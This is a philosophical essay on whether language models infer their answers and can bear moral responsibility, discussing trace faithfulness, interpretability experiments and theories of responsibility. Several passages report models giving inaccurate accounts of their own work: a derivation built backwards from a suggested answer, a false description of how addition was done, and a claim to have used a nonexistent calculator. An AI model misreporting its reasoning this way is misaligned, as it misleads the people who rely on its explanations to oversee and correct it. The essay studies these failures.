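On the causal accounts of basing, an answer can't rest on a trace that did nothing to produce or sustain it, but it may still rest on the grounds that the trace describes. An experienced caseworker might see £19,000 in savings, refuse the claim at once and then write out the comparison for the file. She refused because of the savings, as she correctly wrote, even though writing the notes played no part in her decision. Jia and Mu accept that a model whose answers survive errors planted in its trace could be like her. To find out, an investigator has to change the savings in the file, because changing the trace tests only whether the answer depends on the trace.

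If Kambhampati is right, a trace may influence a model's answer even though the answer does not follow from it. The words may help the model find the answer, as the sunset in Broome's example helped someone remember a building, so deleting them would change the answer.

Sometimes the influence runs through a step that does support the answer. Barez and colleagues describe a study in which Jack Lindsey and colleagues gave a model a trigonometry problem and told it that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that passed through the value 0.8 and ended in 4. The researchers traced the network's internal activity and found that it had worked backwards from the hint, producing 0.8 because it would lead to 4. If an investigator had changed the 0.8 to 0.6, the model might well have ended with 3, and she would have concluded that the step mattered. Yet the model had not arrived at 4 because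 of the 0.8, just as a student who chooses figures to fit an answer she already knows has not inferred the answer from them.

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, try to measure whether a model depends on the right steps. For the answer and for each step, they identify a minimal set of earlier steps that supports it. They then estimate how much information the model draws from those supporting steps (*D*₂) and how much more it draws from the other steps (*D*₁). The unfaithful share is *D*₁/(*D*₁ + *D*₂). Suppose the trace also notes that the applicant was born abroad, which is irrelevant under the rules. If the savings and the limit contribute 0.6 bits to the decision and the birthplace adds another 0.2, the unfaithful share is 25%. Liu and colleagues found that models were less certain of their answers when this share was higher, but the share was not consistently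 related to whether the answers were correct.

This comes closer to what philosophers mean by basing, because it tests whether the steps that influence an answer also support it. But even an unfaithful share of zero would not show that the model inferred its answer. A network that had only learned to write "refused" after "exceeds the limit" would still depend on a step that supports its answer, as long as excess savings did rule applicants out. An investigator could detect this by leaving the step in place and changing whether it supports the conclusion, as in the case of the weekly cash deposits. Most of the experiments on traces change or remove the step instead, so they can't distinguish an inference from an association like the depressive's.

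## Explanations given afterwards, by people and by models

An applicant whose claim is refused will rarely see a reasoning trace. If she asks why the office refused it, a caseworker or a model will explain a decision that already exists. Psychologists have studied such explanations in people for decades and have found many cases of *confabulation*, in which someone sincerely gives a false account of why she judged or acted as she did. Models also misreport how they reached their answers, and some people argue that this leaves no difference between models and people.

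### Four identical pairs of stockings

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study, presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, perhaps because shoppers tend to hold off on choosing what they see first. Nobody mentioned position when interviewers asked for reasons, and virtually everyone denied that it had played a part when asked directly.

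Many of these denials may have been true. If position had no effect, about 13 people would have chosen each pair. If 20 people had instead chosen the pair on the right, position might have changed only seven of those choices, and the other 13 would have been right to say it made no difference to them. Nisbett and Wilson also accept that some people may have denied the effect to avoid looking foolish.

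A shopper who says that her pair felt finer might be reporting her reason correctly. Position could have made the stockings feel finer to her, and she could then have concluded from the feel that they were the best. Her reason would be false, as Othello's was, but she would still have acted on it. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related objection that the experiment tests whether people know the psychological causes of a decision, whereas introspection is directed at the process of deciding. This limits what the experiment shows about introspection, but a refused applicant would still want to know if her name made a caseworker read her bank statements more suspiciously, even if the caseworker correctly reports that the statements looked suspicious.

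Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their own reactions as an outsider would, from general ideas about what usually causes what, because they don't observe what influenced them. In one of their experiments, 152 students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out had no detectable effect on how moving the students found the passage, yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who were shown the description only afterwards predicted nearly the same effect that the others reported.

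On this account, people report their reasons correctly when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. The savings are the obvious reason for a refusal, so the honest caseworker and her prejudiced colleague could both sincerely cite them, but only the honest caseworker would be right.

Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be mistaken, so the experiments can't show how often people misreport their reasons in ordinary life. Critics objected that they never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report, and a reanalysis of a related study found evidence that its subjects had some access to those processes. Nisbett and Wilson allow that people might report more accurately if an experimenter interrupted them mid-decision and had them pay attention to it.

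### Defending a choice one did not make

The stocking study shows an influence on a group, but not which individuals were wrong about their reasons. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to identify them in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had *not* chosen, then asked why they had chosen it.

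Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including swaps they identified in interviews afterwards, they detected no more than 26%. The reasons they gave for the swapped faces were as detailed, emotional and confident as those they gave for faces they had chosen. Some cited features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. Others cited features of the original face, such as a smile when the woman in the photograph they were now holding looked solemn.

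Johansson told the British Psychological Society that the interviews ruled out the possibility that participants had noticed the trick but were too polite to mention it. The interviewers asked increasingly specific questions, then described the trick and let participants pick out any faces they thought the experimenter had swapped. Of those who had noticed nothing, 84% had said they would notice such a swap. The group had found similar effects in earlier computer versions, where people detected 19% of swaps between abstract patterns and 32% to 37% of swaps between faces. It later repeated the result with jams and teas.

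The similarity between the two sets of reasons shows that a listener can't tell a true report from a false one by how it sounds, which is the same problem the applicant had with the two caseworkers' letters. It doesn't establish the radical reading that Johansson and colleagues mention, that people may confabulate even about choices nobody has tampered with. Some of the reasons were also so general that they could have applied to either face.

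The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga studied more extreme cases in patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. In an experiment he ran with Joseph LeDoux in the 1970s, the left half of a patient's brain saw a chicken's claw and the right half saw a snowy scene. The patient then pointed to related pictures, choosing a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. The left half, which controlled his speech, had not seen the snow. When Gazzaniga asked about the shovel, the patient said that you need one to clean out the chicken shed. This is strong evidence that someone can fluently explain an act without any information about its cause. But few people have had this operation, and it cuts a connection that healthy brains can use, so the case doesn't show how often other people do the same.

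### From Dallas to Austin

Researchers can inspect a network in much more detail than a shopper's brain, and can change its internal activity to see the effect. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku this way. Because a single unit in the model often responds to several unrelated things, they trained a substitute network with 30 million *features*, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts, such as Texas. For each prompt, they drew a graph of how the features influenced one another and the answer. The graph describes the substitute network, so they tested it by suppressing or adding the same features in the original model.

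The model completed one prompt, "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". The graph contained a route from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active. When they replaced Texas with California inside the model, it answered "Sacramento".

This looks like an unstated inference. Texas appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the model represented it, and that representation led to the answer it supports. Replacing it with a representation of California changed the answer to the one California supports. This fits Kornblith's definition of reasoning well, since he requires representations to interact because of their content. However, the graph also contained a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin", so if the model had explained that Dallas is in Texas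 and that Austin is the capital of Texas, its explanation would have been correct but incomplete.

A medical example looks more like a comparison of hypotheses. The researchers described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and abdominal pain, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances, which are a sign of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt didn't name preeclampsia, but features representing it were active, and features representing bile duct disorders were active more weakly. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model suggested asking about loss of appetite, which fits a bile duct disorder.

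These experiments change what the model represents, but not whether one thing supports another. An investigator could test the effect of changing that support by adding to the Dallas prompt that Texas has just moved its capital to Houston. A model that simply goes from "Texas" to "Austin" should still answer "Austin". An answer of "Houston" would still leave open Boghossian's question of whether the model, or only a part of it, had made the inference. It is also unclear how common such routes are, because Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

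### How the model adds, and how it explains adding

When the researchers asked the model for 36 + 59, it gave the right answer, 95. It used two routes at once. One produced an estimate near 92, and the other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ended in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. But when they asked how it had got the answer, its explanation was that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

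In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found another unfamiliar method in three mid-sized models. These models represent numbers along a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by a procedure resembling the movement of a clock hand.

Claude's explanation is a good proof that the answer is 95, and it is partly right about the last digits, but it is false as a report of the method because the graph contained no carrying. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through whatever network adjustments produced right answers. Nothing required the explanation to match the method. As in Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, the model gave the usual explanation for an answer of that kind. It is harder to say whether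 the model was sincere, as a person who confabulates is, but the experiment gives no sign that it had access to a correct account and withheld it.

In the addition case, the model calculated correctly but misdescribed its method. The trigonometry case is more serious. The model worked backwards from a suggested answer of 4, so its written calculation did not support the answer. When the researchers suggested other answers, the calculation ended at those instead. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the model calculated the right value whatever they suggested. When given the hard problem without a suggested answer, it wrote that it had used a calculator, although it didn't have one.

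A person who learns that the model misdescribed how it added can still rely on its answer of 95, but she has no such reason to rely on its answer of 4, because the model would have reached a different number if someone had suggested it.

### Models that report their preferences

An obvious explanation can be right by luck, so researchers have tried giving models preferences that no outsider could guess. In 2025 Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, to choose between things such as flats or holidays according to randomly generated weights. Suppose the rule for flats is

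score = 0.7 × light + 0.1 × quiet

where each quality has a rating from 0 to 10. A dark, quiet flat rated 2 for light and 9 for quiet scores 2.3, and a bright, noisy one rated 8 and 1 scores 5.7, so the model learns to choose the second. The training examples showed which option to choose without stating the weights. When Plunkett's team then asked the models how much each quality mattered to them, their answers corresponded fairly well to the weights they had learned. Further training on such questions made the reports more accurate, even for preferences that the researchers had not trained into the models.

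General ideas about what people want in a flat could not have produced these answers. But a model can know that it favours bright flats without having observed how it made any particular choice, just as a caseworker may know that she tends to be strict. The experiment is therefore better evidence that models can know their own dispositions than that they can report the causes of a single decision.

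In 2025, Jack Lindsey tested whether Claude models could report their momentary states. He added the activity pattern for a concept to a model's network and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, and it rarely claimed to detect something when he had added nothing. In a test resembling the swapped photographs, he wrote an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant it. The model usually called the word an accident, but it was more likely to accept the word as its own and give a reason for it if he had also planted the concept of bread in its earlier activity. This suggests that the model checked the word against its earlier state, which most of the people holding the wrong photograph failed to do. But someone who can alter that state can also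 make the model give a reason for a word it did not choose.

### Whether a model predicts itself better than another model does

The students who hadn't read about the crib predicted the same effect that the readers reported, so the readers' reports contained nothing an outsider could not have guessed. Felix Binder and colleagues applied similar reasoning to models in 2024. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour in imagined situations, such as whether it would choose a short-term or a long-term gain, and then trained a second model on records of how the first behaved. If the first model knew about itself only what could be learned from its behaviour, the second should have predicted that behaviour equally well.

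The first model did better. When Binder's team changed its behaviour through further training, its predictions changed to match. But this worked only for simple tasks, and the models had been trained to predict their own behaviour. In 2025 Siyuan Song and colleagues looked for the same advantage in 21 open models, using questions about grammar and about which word comes next. They compared each model's answers with the probabilities it assigned. The answers predicted the model's own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a very similar model. The two sets of results are compatible, since Song's team used different questions and had not trained the models to predict themselves. But they do count against assuming that a model without such training has special knowledge of why it refused a claim.

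### What a model is ready to put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the internal states on which such reports depend. They measured how a slight change to a token's list of numbers, *h*, at layer ℓ would change the lists in the final layer, at the same position in the text and at later ones. They averaged the results over many positions in 1,000 texts:

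*J*ℓ = average of ∂*h*(final) / ∂*h*(ℓ)

From this they calculated a direction for each word. Moving the activity in the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to write "spider" at some point. Because they averaged over many texts, the method picks out states the model can generally put into words, rather than states that happen to produce a word in one sentence.

The researchers then replaced one word's direction with another's. When asked to think of a sport and name it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Soccer", but it answered "Rugby" when they replaced the "Soccer" direction with the "Rugby" direction. This is not very surprising, since they found the directions by their effect on what the model writes. More importantly, the same directions also affected reasoning that the model never wrote down. One prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, and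 replacing "spider" with "ant" inside the model changed its answer from 8 to 6. On 50 similar two-step questions, such swaps produced the expected answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Swapping the intermediate concept had its effect at earlier layers than swapping the answers did. This suggests that the model used the concept to work out the answer, and that the swap didn't work merely because the spider direction contained some of the "8" direction. In another test, the researchers split their representation of each intermediate concept into the part the model could put into words and the rest. Swapping the first part changed 61% of the answers and swapping the rest changed 28%, although the rest made up most of the representation. When they also stopped the rest from affecting the part the model could put into words, swapping the rest changed only 6%.

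A model could therefore report a step correctly because the report and the answer draw on the same state. The addition case shows that this doesn't always happen, and Gurnee and colleagues produced a similar separation on purpose. They gave a model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the model's internal state. The model then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish.

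The altered model is in some ways like Gazzaniga's patient, because the part of the system that produces its reports has lost access to what guides its behaviour. A benefits model might have a similar fault. It could be able to report the applicant's savings but not the effect that the applicant's name had on the decision. Its explanation would then cite the savings and leave out the name. Nobody has shown that this happens in such a model, but the language experiment shows that a network can be built that way.

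The method is limited to concepts that correspond to a single token, and most of the experiments were on Anthropic's own models. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, say that Anthropic's report changed while they were writing their commentary on it, partly in response to their questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes reproducing a small example on an open model, and concludes that the results don't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

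### "People confabulate too"

A false account of how an answer was reached doesn't show that a person or a model failed to infer it. Someone who adds 36 and 59 in her head by rounding 59 up to 60 and taking one off may later describe the schoolbook method out of habit. She has misreported her inference, but she did make one. The human experiments are therefore a good reply to a critic who says that a model didn't infer that 36 + 59 is 95 because it gave a false account of its method. However, a false report also doesn't show that the person or model did infer the answer.

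Anyone who claims that there is *no difference* between people and models would have to show that both misreport their reasons about equally often, and the existing figures can't settle that. The share of swapped faces that participants noticed can't be compared with the share of hints that models acknowledged in their traces, because the first measures noticing a trick and the second measures mentioning an influence. The experimenters also designed both situations to produce mistakes.

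To compare caseworkers and a model fairly, researchers would give both the same files, vary the applicants' names and ask afterwards whether the name had mattered. They would also ask outsiders to guess whether it had. Suppose the caseworkers are right in 80 of 100 cases and outsiders guess correctly in 78, while the model is right in 60 of 100 and outsiders guess correctly about it in only 40. The caseworkers' reports would be more accurate, but the model's would improve more on what an applicant could have worked out for herself.

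Whether someone can learn to correct a false explanation also matters. A caseworker might be sure that names never influence her. If her manager shows her that she refused 40% of applicants with foreign names and 15% of others with similar savings, she may stop trusting her own explanation and start checking her decisions. Training can improve models' explanations too, as Plunkett found, although the training by Hase and Potts mainly improved reports of the kind of hint it had used. Researchers can also compare a model's report with its internal activity far more precisely than they can for a caseworker. Models might therefore become easier to correct than people, but so far researchers have had to train the model or examine its network to correct it.

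The third difference concerns what happens after someone gives a reason. A reason that played no part in a person's original judgement can still help to shape later ones. In a 2018 study, Thomas Strandberg and colleagues asked people for their political opinions, secretly reversed some of the answers and showed people their altered answers. Participants corrected only about half of the reversals. Their opinions then moved towards the false answers, and the change was still there a week later. The change was considerably larger among those who had given arguments for the opinions they supposedly held.

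The prejudiced caseworker might change in the same way. After telling enough applicants that she refuses claims because of savings, she might approve someone with £12,000 in savings and a name she dislikes, because she now thinks of herself as someone who decides by savings. She would then be acting on the reason she had invented, though her explanation of the first refusal would still be false and she might still be responsible for it.

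Gurnee and colleagues found something comparable in a model they trained to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. The improvement largely disappeared when they removed the representations of those principles from the model's internal activity. What a model learns to say about its conduct can therefore affect that conduct. But here the developers chose the principles and changed the weights. A benefits model's explanation to one applicant can't influence how it treats the next unless the office stores the explanation and gives it back to the model.

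## What responsibility requires, and whether inference is part of it

The prejudiced caseworker has to answer for refusing the claim, although she misreports why she refused it. She couldn't defend herself by saying that she never inferred her decision from the savings. So even if a model infers nothing, it may still be responsible for its refusals. That depends on what responsibility requires, and people use the word in more than one sense.

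### Three kinds of responsibility

David Shoemaker, in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011), argues that our moral practices involve three distinct kinds of responsibility. Talbert (2016), in *Responsibility from the Margins*, a review of Shoemaker's book of that name, explains what each kind assesses:

- *Attributability* concerns character. An act is attributable to someone if it shows what she cares about or is committed to, and we respond with admiration or disdain.
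- *Answerability* concerns judgement. Others can ask her to justify what she did, and why she did that instead of something else.
- *Accountability* concerns her regard for other people. We respond with gratitude or anger, and the anger demands that she acknowledge what she has done to them. An accountable person is open to blame or sanctions, and may have to make amends.

Suppose a psychopath cheats a pensioner out of her savings and enjoys her distress. Disdain for him is appropriate because the cruelty is his. But on Shoemaker's view he can't see her distress as a reason against cheating her, so there is little point in asking why he gave it no weight. He also can't take up her point of view, as her anger demands. He is therefore responsible only in the first sense. Shoemaker distinguishes the other two senses using the case of an adult with a mild intellectual disability. It may be unfair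 to criticise her moral judgement, but fair to demand that she feel what she has done to a friend.

In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply to Shoemaker, Smith (2012) holds that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. In her view, accountability is answerability for violating an obligation to others, and attributability is not a kind of responsibility. She counts a person as responsible for whatever others could, in principle, intelligibly ask her to justify. "Why are you so short?" can only be a request for a cause, so a person is not responsible for her own height.

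This disagreement doesn't matter for an ordinary caseworker, who is responsible in all three senses, but it might for a model, which could have some of the relevant capacities and lack others.

### The argument from inference

According to *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?*, an online forum post, anything that could speak and reason before language models existed could also be held to account for what it said. Someone who thinks that models only appear to reason can use this connection to argue that they are not responsible:

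1. One answers only for conclusions that one drew from grounds and could have declined to draw.
2. Models draw no such conclusions.
3. So models answer for nothing.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, defend something close to the second premise. They describe a model's output as a random walk from token to token, in which an apparent conclusion is only "the terminal state of a stochastic trajectory". But that description leaves open whether the network arrives at the probabilities by comparing the savings with the limit. Their further claim that models do not operate on representations of the world is hard to reconcile with the experiments on Othello and the capital of Texas, where altering a model's internal representations changed its answers.

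So the second premise remains unproven. The first may be false, in which case the argument would fail even if models never infer anything.

### Whether people answer only for what they infer

Suppose you forget your mother's birthday. You didn't decide to forget it or infer that you needn't call her. Trakas points out in *Mnemonic agency?* that people commonly blame one another for such lapses. Smith, who made the forgotten birthday a well-known example, thinks this can be fair because what we notice and remember usually reflects what we think matters. Your mother can therefore ask you to answer for forgetting, though it would make no sense to ask this if a head injury had caused it.

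Smith extends this to most beliefs, desires and emotions. They generally reflect how a person weighs reasons, even if she has never thought about those reasons or no longer remembers them. Smith also discusses people who sincerely hold egalitarian views but find themselves treating someone's race as a reason not to hire that person. Their stated beliefs do not settle what they treat as a reason. The prejudiced caseworker could be such a person, and the applicant could demand that she justify her reaction to his name, whatever her letter says about his savings.

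A defender of the first premise could say that you answer for an earlier conclusion, such as that you didn't need to write the birthday in your diary. This sometimes works, but many people have never considered keeping a diary. The premise also requires that the person could have declined the conclusion. *Control, responsibility, and moral assessment* (Smith 2008) discusses philosophers who deny that responsibility depends on choice or voluntary control, and Hieronymi's account of evaluative control supports them. The pupil who couldn't resist the proof about odd numbers can still explain why she accepts it. Maximilian Kiener goes further, arguing that people can be answerable for harm without being at fault.

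Shoemaker thinks people are responsible even for some attitudes that reflect no judgement about reasons. For example, a serial killer's mother may be unable to stop caring about him although she judges him worthless. Her love is attributable to her, but asking her to justify it would be pointless. Smith replies that a mother who had given the same son up for adoption at birth would probably not feel this way, so the love seems to respond to their shared history. She admits she sees no way to settle this disagreement. If Shoemaker is right, the first premise has even more exceptions.

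A weaker premise, that one answers only for what reflects one's own judgement of reasons, would avoid most of these counterexamples. But the argument would need a new second premise, that models make no such judgements. Showing that a model didn't infer a particular answer would not show that it isn't responsible for that answer, just as you aren't excused because you never inferred that you could ignore the birthday.

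Inference also doesn't seem to be sufficient for responsibility. Suppose a four-year-old sees her father hide a parcel, works out that it must be her brother's birthday present and tells him. She has reasoned well, but nobody would hold her accountable for spoiling the surprise as they would an adult. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, says that toddlers can act but are not moral agents, because they lack moral concepts. Such cases are consistent with the first premise, that inference is necessary for responsibility, but they mean that an experiment showing that a model infers its conclusions would not, by itself, show that the model is responsible for them.

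Inference may still matter as an *ability*. It is fair to ask you about the forgotten birthday partly because you can see why birthdays matter to your mother and act on that. It would make little sense to ask a creature that could never respond to a reason. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza set out the best-known theory of this ability in 1998.

### Responding to reasons

Fischer and Ravizza say that responsibility requires *guidance control*. A person has guidance control over an act if the process that actually produced it, which they call the "mechanism", is her own and is moderately responsive to reasons. Fischer (2006) explains in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)* that she need not have been able to do otherwise. We ask what she would have done in other situations only to find out what kind of process was at work in this one.

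*A Problem for Guidance Control* (Todd and Tognazzini, 2008) sets out the two parts of responsiveness. *Receptivity* is the ability to recognise reasons to act differently, including some moral reasons. This recognition must follow an understandable pattern. Suppose you buy a concert ticket for $50. If you would have recognised that $5 million was too much, but not $6 million, your buying process is too strange for you to be responsible for the purchase. *Reactivity* is the ability to act on the reasons one recognises. Fischer and Ravizza require much less reactivity than receptivity. It is enough that, in one possible situation where the same kind of mechanism operates, the person recognises a sufficient reason to act differently and acts differently for that reason.

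Suppose the benefits model's rules let it refer a claim to a manager if a refusal would cause serious harm. An investigator takes the file of the applicant with £19,000 and writes 40 versions, each with a different moral reason for a referral, such as that the applicant will be unable to buy insulin. If the model's traces list the harm as a reason for referral in 36 versions, and the four exceptions all involve rare diseases, the pattern is understandable. If the traces listed the danger of four days without insulin but not of six, the pattern would resemble the concert-goer's.

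A trace can mention insulin without the model recognising the danger as a reason. So, as with the savings club, the investigator should also add a fact that removes the reason, such as that the applicant's sister has already bought the insulin. Even then, Boghossian could ask whether the model took the danger to support a referral or merely responded to it, so his question about inference comes up again in the definition of receptivity.

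Suppose the model actually refers only nine of the 40 claims. That is more than enough for weak reactivity, because Fischer and Ravizza believe a mechanism that can react to one reason can react to any. Todd and Tognazzini report that many commentators reject this claim even for people, and that Fischer later argued the theory could survive without it. The claim is even less plausible for a network, which might have learned from examples to refer only cases involving insulin.

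Todd and Tognazzini's own objection concerns receptivity. In their example, Tony slaps you to amuse his friends. He recognises everyone else's pain as a reason not to slap them, but inexplicably can't recognise yours. He seems to meet the conditions for guidance control, yet it seems unfair to blame him for failing to act on a reason he couldn't recognise. If Fischer and Ravizza reply that he doesn't meet the conditions because his pattern of recognition isn't understandable, they must also excuse him for slapping Jessica, whose pain he does recognise.

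Such a gap would be bizarre in a person but might be ordinary in a model. A model trained on few Welsh examples could recognise medical emergencies in English files and miss them in Welsh ones. Todd and Tognazzini suggest that responsibility requires the agent to be able to recognise the reason that was actually present. If so, good results on 40 English files would not show that the model was responsible for refusing a Welsh-speaking applicant.

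It is also unclear whether the model's mechanism is just the network or also includes the office's instructions and a particular temperature setting. The investigator has to decide this before she starts. Otherwise, she could count a success under one set of instructions as evidence about a refusal under another.

### Whether a model owns its mechanism

The mechanism must also be the agent's *own*. Fischer says that people come to own their mechanisms by taking responsibility for them. A child typically learns, as part of her moral education, that her choices affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame her for them. Ownership therefore depends partly on how she sees herself and partly on her history.

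If a model has no beliefs, it can't take responsibility in Fischer's sense. A model can easily write that its choices have effects and that people may blame it for them, but this is weak evidence that it believes either claim. The model would give better evidence if, after learning that it had wrongly refused one applicant, it checked its similar refusals without being prompted.

The requirement about history raises a question about training. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Derk Pereboom describes Fischer's view of two imaginary cases. In one, somebody designs an agent at the start of his life to act a certain way later. In the other, somebody directly manipulates an agent at the time of the act. Fischer thinks the first agent can be responsible but the second can't, because the second doesn't act from a mechanism of his own.

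Suppose two models refuse applicants with foreign names more often than other applicants with similar savings. One picked up this bias from its pretraining text. The other acquired it after release, when the benefits office trained it further (*fine-tuned* it) on 5,000 old decisions by prejudiced caseworkers. Pretraining resembles Fischer's initial design, while fine-tuning resembles manipulation. So the first model's bias might be its own, if the model met the other conditions, but the second's would not be.

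But both kinds of training adjust the weights in much the same way, so the method can't explain the difference. Posttraining is also hard to classify, since it comes after pretraining but before anyone uses the model. On Fischer's view, the answer depends on whether an agent had already taken responsibility for its mechanism. If the model first acquired the necessary beliefs about itself during posttraining, then posttraining would be more like an upbringing than like manipulation, because no agent owned the mechanism before then.

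Later fine-tuning could also be education if the model could assess what it was being taught. A caseworker on a training course can challenge the instructor's view of foreign applicants, but ordinary fine-tuning changes a model's weights whether or not the model would have objected. An office that trains a model this way therefore weakens any claim that the resulting refusals are the model's own.

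### Sampling is not choosing

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, denies that transformer-based models meet even these conditions. The argument has five steps:

1. Moral responsibility requires *commitment-bearing agency*, which means that an agent's acts express commitments it can justify or repudiate.
2. Such agency requires intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to regard one's acts as one's own.
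3. Such agency is the kind of free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Transformer-based systems have neither intrinsic intentionality nor that capacity, and so lack this kind of free will.
5. Therefore they are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

In philosophy, *intentionality* means being about something. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and Keshet calls this kind of intentionality *derived*. A person's thought that there is a dog in the yard is about the dog for the person herself, so its intentionality is *intrinsic*. If there is no dog, she is mistaken, whereas a thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is only faulty.

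The title refers to the random selection of tokens, which Keshet says makes a model's answers unpredictable but doesn't make the model their author. Keshet is right about the model that refused seven times in ten, but that doesn't show that models can't choose. Whether an answer was a choice would depend on what happened in the network, not on the sampling.

Keshet answers four objections in an appendix. The first draws on Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, the strategy of predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires. The objection is that if the strategy works, the system is an agent. Keshet replies that successfully predicting a system this way doesn't make its states meaningful to it. The second objection is functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by what they do, so that a network with the right organisation would have them. Keshet replies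 that matching inputs and outputs is not enough. But functionalists usually also care about the states in between, which the experiments on networks' internal activity examine.

The third objection is that responsibility requires only the right kind of responsiveness to reasons, as Fischer and Ravizza hold. Keshet accepts this but says that models lack such responsiveness because "statistical correlations" govern their behaviour instead of reasons. However, behaviour governed by correlations can also be responsive to reasons, since a network could have learned from those correlations to distinguish sound objections from unsound ones.

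The last objection is that models produce sophisticated moral arguments. Keshet replies that a model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep promises and justify breaking them in another, with no capacity to reconcile the two. Studies of consistency have found that models do contradict themselves in this way. But people can also contradict themselves and still be responsible, so Keshet's reply depends on the claim that models have *no capacity* to reconcile what they say, and Keshet gives no test for that.

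### Whether a model's states can mean anything to it

The fourth step depends heavily on intrinsic intentionality. Keshet denies it to models mainly because they learn from text, in which words are connected only to other words. He concedes that some models also process images and sound, but argues that text still dominates their answers. That is a claim about current performance, which better training might change.

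*First-person representations and responsible agency in AI* (Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller, 2021) points to theories on which a state can represent something without anyone interpreting it. On Nicholas Shea's theory, a system has representations if it uses internal states that correspond to the world to produce some result, and if a stabilising process explains why it reliably produces that result. Natural selection and learning from feedback are both stabilising processes. The Othello model seems to meet both conditions. Training rewarded correct predictions, and the model made them using an internal state that corresponded to the board, before any researcher had looked for that state.

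Keshet could say that the board still doesn't mean anything *to the model*. If meaning something to the model requires conscious experience, his argument depends on a claim about consciousness that he doesn't defend. If it only requires that the system itself use the representation to guide what it does, the Othello model meets the requirement. He says he is neutral about what intentionality ultimately is, but without a more definite account, a critic can't tell what a network would have to do to have it.

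His second requirement, that agents regard their acts as their own, is harder to dismiss. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller think it explains much of our reluctance to hold machines responsible. In their example, Marta takes a test that changes the colour of her nose if she has COVID-19. The lighting hides the change, so she goes to the cinema. A neighbour shouts that Marta is going to the cinema with COVID-19. If she doesn't realise the neighbour means her, she can believe this without knowing "*I* am going to the cinema with COVID-19", and so she isn't responsible for going there with the disease.

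A model might similarly read in a log that "the assistant refused claim 4071" without representing the refusal as its own. It could still write "I refused the claim", because it has learned when people use "I". Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller argue that even a complete description of the world doesn't supply this first-person knowledge. They think artificial systems could meet the other usual conditions for responsibility, including foreseeing consequences and representing an act as wrong. Whether a system could also have first-person knowledge depends on how first-person thought works, and nobody yet has the correct theory of that.

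### The case for a responsible machine

Some writers set the standard low enough for existing systems to meet. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, proposes that an AI system controls any action that results from the correct operation of its program. A payroll program from the 1990s would meet this condition, so it does little to separate responsible systems from others. *Moral Agency in Silico* (2024) places systems on a spectrum, with thermostats at zero and language models as "partial" moral agents because they can respond to reasons. But it is hard to understand what partial responsibility means without knowing which sense of responsibility is intended, since a model might be fully answerable and not accountable at all.

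*Beyond Personhood* (2024) cites the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, who hold that an agent must control the options it judges to be responsible for them. A model might represent a refusal as cruel, but if the office's software gave it no way to approve or refer the claim, it would not be responsible for that refusal, however good its moral judgement was.

Semler asks whether a robot built without conscious experience could be a moral agent, meaning something that can act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does. She argues that it could have all four of the necessary capacities: action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding.

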